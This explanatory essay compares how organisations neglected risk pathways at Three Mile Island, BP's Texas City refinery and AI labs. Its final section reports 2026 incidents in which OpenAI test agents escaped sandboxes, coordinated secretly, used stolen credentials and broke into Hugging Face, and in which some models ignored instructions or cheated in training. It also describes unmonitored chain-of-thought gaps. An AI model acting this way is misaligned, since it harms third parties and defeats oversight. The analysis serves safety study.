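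The pressure was falling at the same time, which pointed to a leak. The crew had never practised for a rising pressuriser level with falling pressure, because the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, trained them on a simulator that could not show the two together. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the panel did not separate the important ones from the rest. The pipe behind the relief valve was hot, but it had been hot for months because a valve was already leaking slightly, so the operators did not take the temperature as proof that the relief valve was stuck open.

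Over the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 120,000 litres of water, more than a third of what the cooling system held. While the main pumps ran, they pushed a mixture of water and steam through the core, which still removed some heat. After the crew switched them off, the steam and water separated, leaving the top of the core uncovered. The fuel tubes overheated and reacted with the steam to form hydrogen, a reaction that also later occurred at Fukushima. A supervisor who had just come on shift had the block valve closed, but the crew took nearly another hour to restore high-pressure injection.

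The Kemeny Commission judged that the accident would have been minor if the operators had closed the block valve early or left the injection pumps on.

### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

Almost the same thing had already happened at Davis-Besse, another Babcock and Wilcox plant, near Toledo, Ohio. On 24 September 1977 part of a protection system gave a false signal, which closed a feedwater valve. The reactor heated up, its water expanded, and the relief valve opened. According to the NRC, the relief valve received nine open and close signals in 40 seconds and then stuck open.

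| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power level | 9% | 97% |
| First fault | A false signal closed a feedwater valve | The feedwater pumps stopped |
| Backup feedwater | One of two pumps ran too slowly to supply its steam generator | Closed valves blocked it for eight minutes |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Pressuriser level | Rose to its maximum | Rose to the top of the scale |
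| High-pressure injection | Crew shut it off | Crew cut it back |
| Leak lasted | 20 to 25 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Fuel | Undamaged | About half the core melted |

The NRC data sheet *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977) records that the cooling water reached its boiling point within six minutes, much as it did at Three Mile Island. It reports that the block valve was closed at about 25 minutes, while the Kemeny Commission gives about 20.

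The fuel survived mainly because the reactor was new and running at low power, so it produced little decay heat, and because somebody noticed the open valve in time. The crew had made the same mistake of switching off the pumps. Their shift supervisor, Derivan, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that both crews did what their instructors had taught them. Leaving the pumps alone would have made the event "a no-never-mind", he writes, so he asks who really made the error. He also points out that switching the pumps off took both plants outside the design basis for a small leak, because the calculations had assumed the water would keep flowing.

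The Kemeny Commission concluded that the operators' actions were the main factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. But it blamed those actions largely on poor training, unclear procedures, the control room's design and the failure of several organisations to learn from earlier incidents. Its account is closer to Derivan's than the common summary "operator error" suggests.

Unlike the Mozambican crash before Germanwings, Davis-Besse was a precursor in the strict sense.

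### The warnings that stopped on the way

Babcock and Wilcox sent engineers to Davis-Besse, and one of them, Joseph Kelly, wrote to colleagues in November 1977 that operators needed clearer guidance on when to stop the injection pumps. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, made the point more forcefully. He wrote that at full power the same mistake would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed that operators keep the pumps on until the water was well below its boiling point. Under that rule, the operators at Three Mile Island should have kept the pumps running, but they cut back the flow.

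When the accident happened, 13 months after Dunn's memo, no new instructions had reached the plants. The company's customer service staff worried that the rule might fill the pressuriser completely and force water through the relief valves. The worry was reasonable, but it needed an engineer's analysis and a decision. In August 1978 the staff asked another department to settle the question, and by March 1979 it had not given them a proper answer.

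Warnings came from more than one company. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity producer, had analysed how the pressuriser level could rise while the pressure fell. His work went to Babcock and Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. In January 1978 an NRC official wrote that operators might make this mistake. None of these organisations warned the power companies before the accident. The Kemeny Commission counted 11 earlier failures of this kind of relief valve, nine of which left the valve open.

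Hindsight bias makes these documents look more prominent than they were. Power companies sent the NRC thousands of incident reports, and the Davis-Besse incident had ended without damage. Dunn's memo is harder to discount. Dunn wrote it before the accident, describing the mistake and its likely consequence and proposing a remedy that would have required little more than a letter from the company to its customers.

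### What the Reactor Safety Study had found

In October 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had spent three years estimating how often each chain of failures in a reactor would occur, using the method now called probabilistic risk assessment. The team studied one pressurised water reactor and one boiling water reactor.

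The study treated loss-of-coolant accidents by the size of the hole.

| Size of break | Estimated frequency per reactor |
|---|---|
| More than 6 inches (15 cm) across | Once in 10,000 years |
| 2 to 6 inches | Once in about 3,300 years |
| ½ to 2 inches | Once in 1,000 years |

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the pressurised water reactor, the smallest class of break accounted for a little under half of that risk. Roughly another quarter came from transients, which are disturbances such as a loss of feedwater that force a reactor to shut down. The large break accounted for less than a tenth. Three Mile Island began as a transient and became a small break when the valve stuck open.

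The small break ranked so high mainly because it was ten times as likely as the large one. The rules had already greatly reduced the danger from the large break, but the danger from the small one remained.

By the time of the accident, American reactors had operated for more than 400 years in total. The Kemeny Commission wrote that, on the study's figures, an accident like the one at Three Mile Island should have been expected in that time. The Commission must have meant serious small leaks in general, because a rate of one meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation would give only a 2% chance of a meltdown in 400.

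The study did not predict the accident itself. The human errors it modelled were mainly forgotten steps and valves left in the wrong position, not a crew switching off working emergency pumps because they misunderstood the state of the plant. It also did not examine a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, whose steam generators hold less water than those of other makers and so boil dry sooner when the feedwater stops.

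### Why the finding changed little

Most readers focused on the study's summary, which compared the danger from 100 nuclear plants with that from other hazards and concluded that the plants were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people. Supporters of nuclear power used this to argue that reactors were safe enough, and critics attacked the figure. The ranking of accidents got less attention, though it would have been more useful to the NRC's own engineers.

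The licensing process also had no obvious place for the study's findings. An applicant met the rules by showing that a plant could cope with a fixed list of accidents, regardless of how likely each one was. Acting on the study would have meant moving staff and research money from a problem with detailed rules to one that depended on training and control-room design.

In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC. It found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers, but it praised the method. It also wrote that the NRC's research and regulation gave too little priority to transients, small breaks and human error, which the study had shown to be important. In January 1979, two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. It did not reject the whole study, but the decision made its staff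 more cautious about relying on the results.

Doubt about the study's totals was a poor reason to ignore its ranking of small breaks above large ones. If all breaks were ten times more frequent than the study estimated, small breaks would still be the larger problem. Only errors that affected small and large breaks differently could reverse the order, and the Lewis group's remarks point against a reversal.

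### What the containment did

The best defence of the large-break programme is the reactor's containment, a thick concrete building lined with steel. Engineers had designed it to hold the pressure if the largest pipe broke and nearly all the cooling water turned to steam. The building held on the afternoon of the accident, when hydrogen burned inside it and raised the pressure by about 28 pounds per square inch (1.9 bar), roughly half the design pressure of 60.

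The Kemeny Commission estimated that people living within 80 kilometres received an average radiation dose of less than 1% of what they get from natural sources in a year. It expected either no additional cancers or too few to detect, and found that the main health effect was mental distress. About 144,000 people temporarily left the area. The commission also calculated that, even if the fuel had melted through the reactor vessel, the building and the rock below it would probably have contained most of the radioactive material, though it warned that this depended on its assumptions.

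The argument that preparing for the largest accident also covers smaller ones was partly right. A strong containment building works in much the same way whatever caused the leak, and the emergency pumps started on time. The main gap was that the crew did not know when to leave the pumps running.

Even the containment building was partly designed around a large break. It sealed its outgoing pipes automatically only when the pressure inside rose by about 4 pounds per square inch. A broken main pipe would have raised the pressure that much within seconds, but the leak through the relief valve took almost four hours. Pumps carried water from the building's floor to a neighbouring building until an operator switched them off. The commission traced most of the radioactive release to leaks in another system, which the crew needed to manage the reactor's water.

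None of this shows that the government was wrong to study the large break. In 1971 nobody knew whether emergency cooling would work, and a large break could have had much worse consequences than a leak that a crew could stop by closing a valve. The case for changing priorities became strong only in 1975. After that the small break was a neglected pathway, because the NRC had estimated that it was the greater risk but left no comparison explaining why that estimate should not affect operator training. The reactor clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

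## Injury rates and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, called it the worst industrial accident in the United States since 1990. Yet before the explosion the refinery's injury rate was a third of the industry average, and BP's managers took this as a sign that the site was becoming safer.

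Managers at Texas City judged the risk of an explosion by an injury rate that mostly counted falls, cuts and similar injuries. Their mistake differed from the one at Three Mile Island, where engineers had prepared for the wrong size of leak.

### Personal safety and process safety

After the explosion BP appointed a panel to examine safety at its five American refineries. It is usually called the Baker Panel, after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about keeping flammable or poisonous material inside the pipes and tanks, and it deals with leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and faulty instruments.

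Personal injuries and process accidents need different barriers. A safety harness protects a worker on a ladder, but it doesn't stop a corroded pipe from leaking. A company can therefore become very good at preventing falls while its pipes get worse.

A company can measure its progress in preventing injuries more easily than its progress in preventing explosions. The usual American measure is the recordable injury rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. At a hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers and a rate of 1, about 20 people are hurt or made ill each year, which is enough to show a trend within a few years. Suppose the same refinery can expect an explosion once in 30 years, and poor maintenance raises that to once in 15. The injury rate stays the same in any year without an explosion. The chance of ten years with no explosion falls only from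 71% to 50%, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the refinery is well maintained. American officials made a similar mistake when they took quiet years as proof that aviation security worked.

The official American rate leaves out deaths. BP included them, but counted a death the same as an injury.

### How the tower overfilled

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents. The accident began in a unit that made ingredients for petrol, where a 52-metre tower separated a liquid into light and heavy parts by heating it. During a startup, the tower should have held about two metres of liquid at the bottom.

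The gauge that measured this liquid worked only within the lowest 2.7 metres of the tower. On the night before the accident, the crew filled it to just above that range. One high-level alarm sounded, but a second one failed and nobody noticed. The lead operator went home about an hour early, leaving a one-line entry in the logbook.

In the morning, managers understood that the startup would not go ahead because the storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the crew. The day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and had them begin the startup. After a muddled conversation about which tank to use, the operator at the control panel closed the valve that let liquid out of the bottom of the tower. From 9:51 the crew pumped in more liquid, at about 2,200 litres a minute. The supervisor left an hour later because of a family emergency, and nobody experienced replaced him.

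| Time | Liquid in the tower | Level on the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 20 metres | 2.64 metres |
| 11:50 | 30 metres | 2.6 metres |
| 12:42 | 43 metres | 2.4 metres |
| 13:04 | 48 metres | 2.4 metres |

The gauge showed a slowly falling level, which the operator thought was normal as the tower heated up. The crew could not check the level by eye because the glass for viewing the liquid had been too dirty to read for several years. The control screen did not make it obvious that liquid was entering the tower and none was leaving.

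When the pressure rose at 12:41, the crew blamed overheating. They released some gas, turned down the furnace and opened the outlet valve. This was sensible, but it made the tower overflow sooner. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming liquid. The contents of the tower expanded and began to boil, so the level kept rising even though more liquid was now leaving than entering.

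At about 13:14 liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran 45 metres down the outside. The liquid's weight raised the pressure at the bottom of the pipe and forced open three relief valves. In six minutes they released about 196,500 litres into a vessel called a blowdown drum.

The drum had a 34-metre chimney that was open to the air. A safer system would have held back the liquid and burned off the gas in a flare. Liquid filled the drum and the chimney and spouted about six metres above the top. About 28,700 litres fell to the ground, evaporating on the way, and formed a flammable cloud. The cloud ignited at 13:20, most likely from the engine of a pickup truck idling about eight metres from the drum.

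All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near office trailers, the closest of which was 37 metres from the drum. Twelve of the 20 people in one trailer died, as did three people in another. None of the contractors in the area was needed for the startup. BP's rules required managers to confirm beforehand that nonessential people had left, but nobody checked.

### An ordinary startup

The crew's mistakes were common. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined computer records of 19 startups over five years, including the one that led to the explosion. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge. Operators deliberately kept the level high because too little liquid could damage the furnace. They understood that danger but not the danger of overfilling the tower, much as the crew at Three Mile Island had learned to fear a full pressuriser.

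The refinery's engineers also missed the danger. None of their formal hazard studies of the unit, in 1993, 1998 and 2003, considered that an overfilled tower could send liquid out of the drum. In February 1994 another tower in the same unit had overfilled and released a cloud of vapour through the same blowdown system. This was a precursor in the strict sense, but the 1998 study did not discuss it. The blowdown system had eight serious releases before 2005, and the company investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

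Concerns about the drum's design went back to the early 1990s. Amoco, an American oil company that owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, planned in 1991 to get rid of such drums. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, but withdrew the citation after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. Amoco dropped a later plan to replace all these drums because it would have cost $400 million. In 1997 it replaced the worn-out drum with another of the same kind, although its own standards called for a flare. BP's engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

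The companies neglected this pathway. They knew what a flare would cost, but the agency does not report that they compared that cost with the risk of leaving the drum open to the air.

### What BP measured and rewarded

Texas City had a large programme to prevent injuries. In 2004 BP trained nearly all its employees there to watch for unsafe behaviour, and they reported 48,000 observations. The Baker Panel found that BP had significantly improved personal safety at its American refineries.

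Pay reinforced the emphasis on injuries. Under the site's bonus plan, cutting costs counted for 50% of the total and safety for 10%. In 2003–2004 the plan's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Managers' individual contracts also covered deaths, days off work and vehicle accidents, but not leaks or overdue inspections.

The refinery did collect figures on process safety. A manager and four coordinators tracked them, but the results did not affect anyone's bonus.

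| Measure | What happened | Part of the bonus in 2003–2004? |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever", according to a presentation in July 2004 | Yes |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | Rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 | No |
| Process-safety tasks completed | Fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 | No, removed in 2003 |

The rise in leaks is far too large to be chance, although better reporting could explain part of it. The process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since it stopped counting towards bonuses.

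In 2004, the year with the lowest injury rate, three workers died at Texas City. One fell inside a tower, and the other two opened a pipe and were killed by hot water and steam. A fire that year also caused $30 million in damage.

### What managers knew

BP's managers had plenty of information besides the injury rate, which might have been misleading on its own. In 2002 a new site director thought the equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study counted more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years and warned of a possible major accident. It called personal safety excellent but found weaknesses in process safety, such as poor maintenance and training. Executives in London saw the study.

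A second study that year traced the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance. Maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. One refinery manager judged this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. The refinery's central training staff shrank from 28 to eight.

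In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. In the same period executives asked for another 25% cut in investment, and the site manager won back less than half of it. The safety plan, dated 15 March 2005, warned that the refinery was likely to kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Two days later the site manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

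Three BP engineers had warned that days off work were a poor guide to process safety. They reached this conclusion in a 2004 article about the lessons of three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. One of the engineers was the process-safety manager at Texas City.

The clearest evidence that the injury rate affected a decision comes from BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining. He told investigators that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

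### BP's side, and the regulator's

BP's own investigation put more weight on the people in the unit. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company's final report said that one of the critical factors was that staff did not follow procedures. Staff did break several rules, but they had done much the same in most earlier startups without anyone investigating, so blaming one crew explains little.

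The Baker Panel did not find enough evidence to say whether BP ever deliberately withheld funds from safety to save money. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33% in 2003–2004, though much of the increase went on breakdowns. An outside firm also found that the refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. To managers, the site looked expensive and had few injuries, so further savings seemed reasonable. Years of neglect could also explain the high cost.

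BP was not alone in relying on injury rates, as the Baker Panel acknowledged. OSHA used them to help decide which workplaces to inspect, although it had reason to know better. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA reported that the petrochemical industry had fewer injuries than the rest of manufacturing and promised to consider the risk of catastrophes when choosing inspections. But from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors made no planned visits to oil refineries under OSHA's full process-safety inspection programme. After the explosion, they found 301 violations of the most serious kind at Texas City, and OSHA fined BP $21 million.

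### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people, and the well leaked for 87 days. The rig belonged to the drilling company Transocean and had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Managers from both companies had flown out that day, partly to congratulate the crew. Hours before the explosion, people on the rig misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. This is weaker evidence against relying on injury rates than Texas City, where an executive explained how the figure had influenced a decision. It still shows that a site can have a good injury record while a critical barrier is failing.

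In 2022, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caused a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries that the Baker Panel had examined. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the Board's report on the fire referred back to Texas City.

### Do minor injuries predict disasters?

In a 1931 book, H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would also reduce the number of large ones. Heinrich also blamed 88% of accidents on people's unsafe acts. In 2001, managers at Texas City used almost the same figure, 90%, when they called for more effort on workers' behaviour.

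Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's numbers, because his original records are not available. More basically, Heinrich was writing about accidents of the same kind. If 330 people trip on the same step, one will plausibly break a hip, but it does not follow that a refinery with fewer trips will have fewer explosions. Trevor Kletz, a process-safety specialist whom the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, observed that many companies with serious process accidents had very low injury rates, which had made them complacent.

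Heinrich's idea is still useful within a single pathway. Disasters are too rare to count, so a company has to count more common events, and it is sensible to choose those that share the disaster's first steps. At Texas City these were leaks, towers filled beyond the range of the gauge, and relief valves opening. All were frequent, and the refinery's computers had recorded the tower levels for years.

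### Process-safety indicators

Safety specialists divide such measures into two groups. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as leaks. Leading indicators, such as the number of overdue inspections, show whether people are maintaining the barriers. In 2006 the British safety regulator published guidance on using both. A year later the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard for these indicators at refineries.

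The institute published its standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. It sorts events into four tiers:

1. the most serious releases of material
2. smaller releases
3. near misses that put demands on the safety systems, such as a process going beyond its safe limits
4. signs of how well the site is run, such as overdue inspections or unfinished repairs

Companies report the first two tiers publicly and use the other two mainly inside their own plants. The tiers clearly improve on the injury rate, since Texas City's overfilled towers would have counted in the third. But serious releases are rare at any one plant, so the public figures are most useful for judging whole companies or the industry. The more frequent warnings in the lower tiers stay inside the company, where managers may ignore them, as BP's did.

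The evidence from Texas City on tying such measures to pay is mixed. Completion of safety tasks declined after it stopped affecting bonuses, which suggests the money had helped. However, BP's investigation of the 2004 fire concluded that the site's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes, and the 2005 safety plan said staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. Paying for a low number of leaks could therefore lead staff to leave leaks unreported instead of preventing them. Bonuses are safer for work that somebody else can verify, such as inspecting a pipe or repairing a gauge.

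## AI companies' release rules and the testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest AI models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task step by step on its own. Over one weekend, hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of these agents and never planned to.

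Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had published rules for handling dangerous models. The rules were strictest for public release, although they also included the danger of a model misbehaving inside the company.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The company tests what a new model can do against thresholds it set in advance and adds safeguards if the model crosses one. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that many include conditions for halting development and a schedule of tests during training, before deployment and afterwards.

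In July 2026, OpenAI was using the version of its *Preparedness Framework* dated 15 April 2025. It covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Three areas met these criteria.

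| Area | "High" capability | "Critical" capability | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release; protection against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment" |
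| AI self-improvement | Gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Security controls |

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so its rule was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had.

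Before each deployment, staff run automated tests and write up the results. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or somebody he names, makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it.

### What the rules required inside the company

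OpenAI planned for two ways a model could cause severe harm. A malicious user might exploit it, or the model might be misaligned and do harm on its own, against its developers' aims. The protections against malicious users are training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do and checking who they are. These protections are all tied to external release.

Protection against a misaligned model also applies to internal deployment, the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. OpenAI's reason, given in its table of cybersecurity rules, is that a model that could get past the company's sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or monitoring might undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. This broadly describes what went wrong in 2026.

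The rule did not make clear whether it covered test runs, however, because OpenAI did not define "large-scale" or say whether a test counted as deployment. The framework treats testing as a way to measure danger before deployment and barely addresses the damage that testing itself could do. Testing also requires removing a barrier, because OpenAI measures the most a model can do with a version that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons.

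The security controls for High models did apply during development. They include layered defences, limited access to systems and staff on call around the clock. These are standard good practice against human intruders and dishonest employees, but OpenAI did not adapt them for cases where the intruder is the model being tested.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, welcomed the attention to internal deployment, because the previous version had given misalignment a single sentence. But it pointed out that only a High rating in cybersecurity clearly triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, and that OpenAI never said how strong the evidence for those safeguards had to be. It also objected that OpenAI still planned its testing around the date of deployment.

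American state laws required even less. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, California's law, the only one in force in July 2026, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on it regularly to a state office. It sets no minimum standard, and the reports are not public. One commentator quoted in the article thought the Hugging Face break-in would not have been reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

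### What happened in 2026

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but it did not know whose model was behind the breach. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account, published on 26 August with a longer technical report. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some copied private test data to a public page. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

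The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports OpenAI's finding that the agents had also used login details for four accounts on four other services, two of them read-only. OpenAI found no wider effect on those services.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the researchers found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages when they were supposed to work separately, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The unreleased model ran 95% of the agents. OpenAI has since deactivated it.

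The test itself partly explains the incident. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents kept trying where a person would probably have given up, and OpenAI had not taught them well enough to stop. The break-in did not improve their scores.

Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during wrongly configured tests. Anadolu Agency put the number of organisations at three. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had broken into real systems during testing before release.

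California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and the 80 incidents may not be equally serious.

### The signs before the break-in

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem in the weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

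| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early May or before | An unreleased OpenAI model ignores an instruction to keep its test results private and posts them on a public website |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Another team follows up an automatic security flag and finds more evidence of the same activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity crashes an internal service, then repairs the service and resumes testing |
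| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The first entry relies on Transformer's estimate that OpenAI disclosed the episode at least ten weeks after it happened. OpenAI took the model out of use, improved its safeguards and then resumed using it internally. The late-May and June observations were precursors in the strict sense, because agents in OpenAI's research systems were already doing what later led to the break-in but had not yet harmed another company.

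The late-May warning did not reach the people who handled the incident on 5 July. OpenAI found that they did not know about the messages between agents or understand why they mattered. They treated the crash as a fault in one service and fixed it, much as Babcock and Wilcox's customer service staff had treated the Davis-Besse memo as a narrow technical question. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

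Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took a milder view in early August, before the full reports came out. He argued that a company training a model on thousands of tasks in parallel could easily miss a few agents that had begun leaving each other messages. He thought this explained the lax monitoring but did not excuse it. His argument is weaker for the period after late May, because an OpenAI team had already seen such messages by then.

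### The monitors that were switched off

OpenAI already had a tool that might have stopped the break-in. Its models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this text and alert staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the July tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported.

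Afterwards OpenAI ran the July records through its current monitors and concluded that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a later replay with an expanded system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

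These replays probably overstate how well the monitors would have worked. In its retrospective analysis, OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from this incident, so they should be able to detect it. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had failed to act on the signs in May and June.

In a second incident, in September, a model in training exploited a configuration mistake and reached the live internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. After the July break-in, OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong. The September breach was smaller and security staff were presumably on alert, but the gap in detection time is hard to explain by those differences alone.

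On a test OpenAI built after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding computer systems when they ran with the company's release safeguards, the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI had protected its public products better than its own tests.

This does not mean OpenAI should have run the test with all of those protections. Some would have defeated its purpose, which was to find out what the model could do without restraint. But monitoring an agent's reasoning need not change what the agent can do, and better isolation would not have spoiled the results either.

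The outside investigation can confirm only part of this account. The three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first sign in May and the agents' last days inside OpenAI's systems. Jackson and Ford add that OpenAI did not let the researchers use the model that ran most of the agents, and that the researchers received much fuller data only near the end. With more than a million messages to read, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity.

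METR has since argued that independent researchers should be able to determine which safeguards were active during such an incident, what caused the behaviour and whether the company's fixes would address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

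The research organisation Epoch AI published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) the day after OpenAI's announcement. It argues that nobody could easily have predicted the details, but that published tests had already shown frontier models to be capable of such an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and an Anthropic model could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. A testing firm had also seen Sol find previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

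Epoch AI wrote its analysis after the break-in, so hindsight bias may have made the evidence look clearer than it had been. But the tests were done before the break-in, which makes the argument stronger than one based on recollections that people had been worried. The same evidence also explains some of the surprise, because Sol and Anthropic's model were far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. A company that judged its newest models by the previous ones would have underestimated them.

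An AI agent that can break into a company will not necessarily try to. Epoch AI called the agents' choice to break in a very important part of the incident, and did not claim it was predictable. One of the three outside investigators titled a post about the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If somebody who studies such behaviour for a living did not expect the attack, OpenAI's managers have some excuse for not expecting it either.

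There had been hints of this as well. The UK institute had recently described a model that was accidentally given an impossible hacking task and tried to get into the testing system itself, which set off a security alert. There were also hints in OpenAI's own records. After the incident, the company found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run behind the main model, a trend it could have looked for earlier.

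By early July, there was written evidence that the models could carry out such an attack and that models sometimes went outside the limits of a test. OpenAI knew that its safeguards in these tests were weaker than those in its public products. Different teams and organisations held these facts, and nobody seems to have put them together.

### The case for an ordinary security failure

On another reading, OpenAI's rules had little to do with the incident. Intruders used previously unknown software flaws in an environment that OpenAI had tested, and staff saw signs but did not pass them on. Companies suffer break-ins for these reasons every year and respond by fixing the flaws and improving communication.

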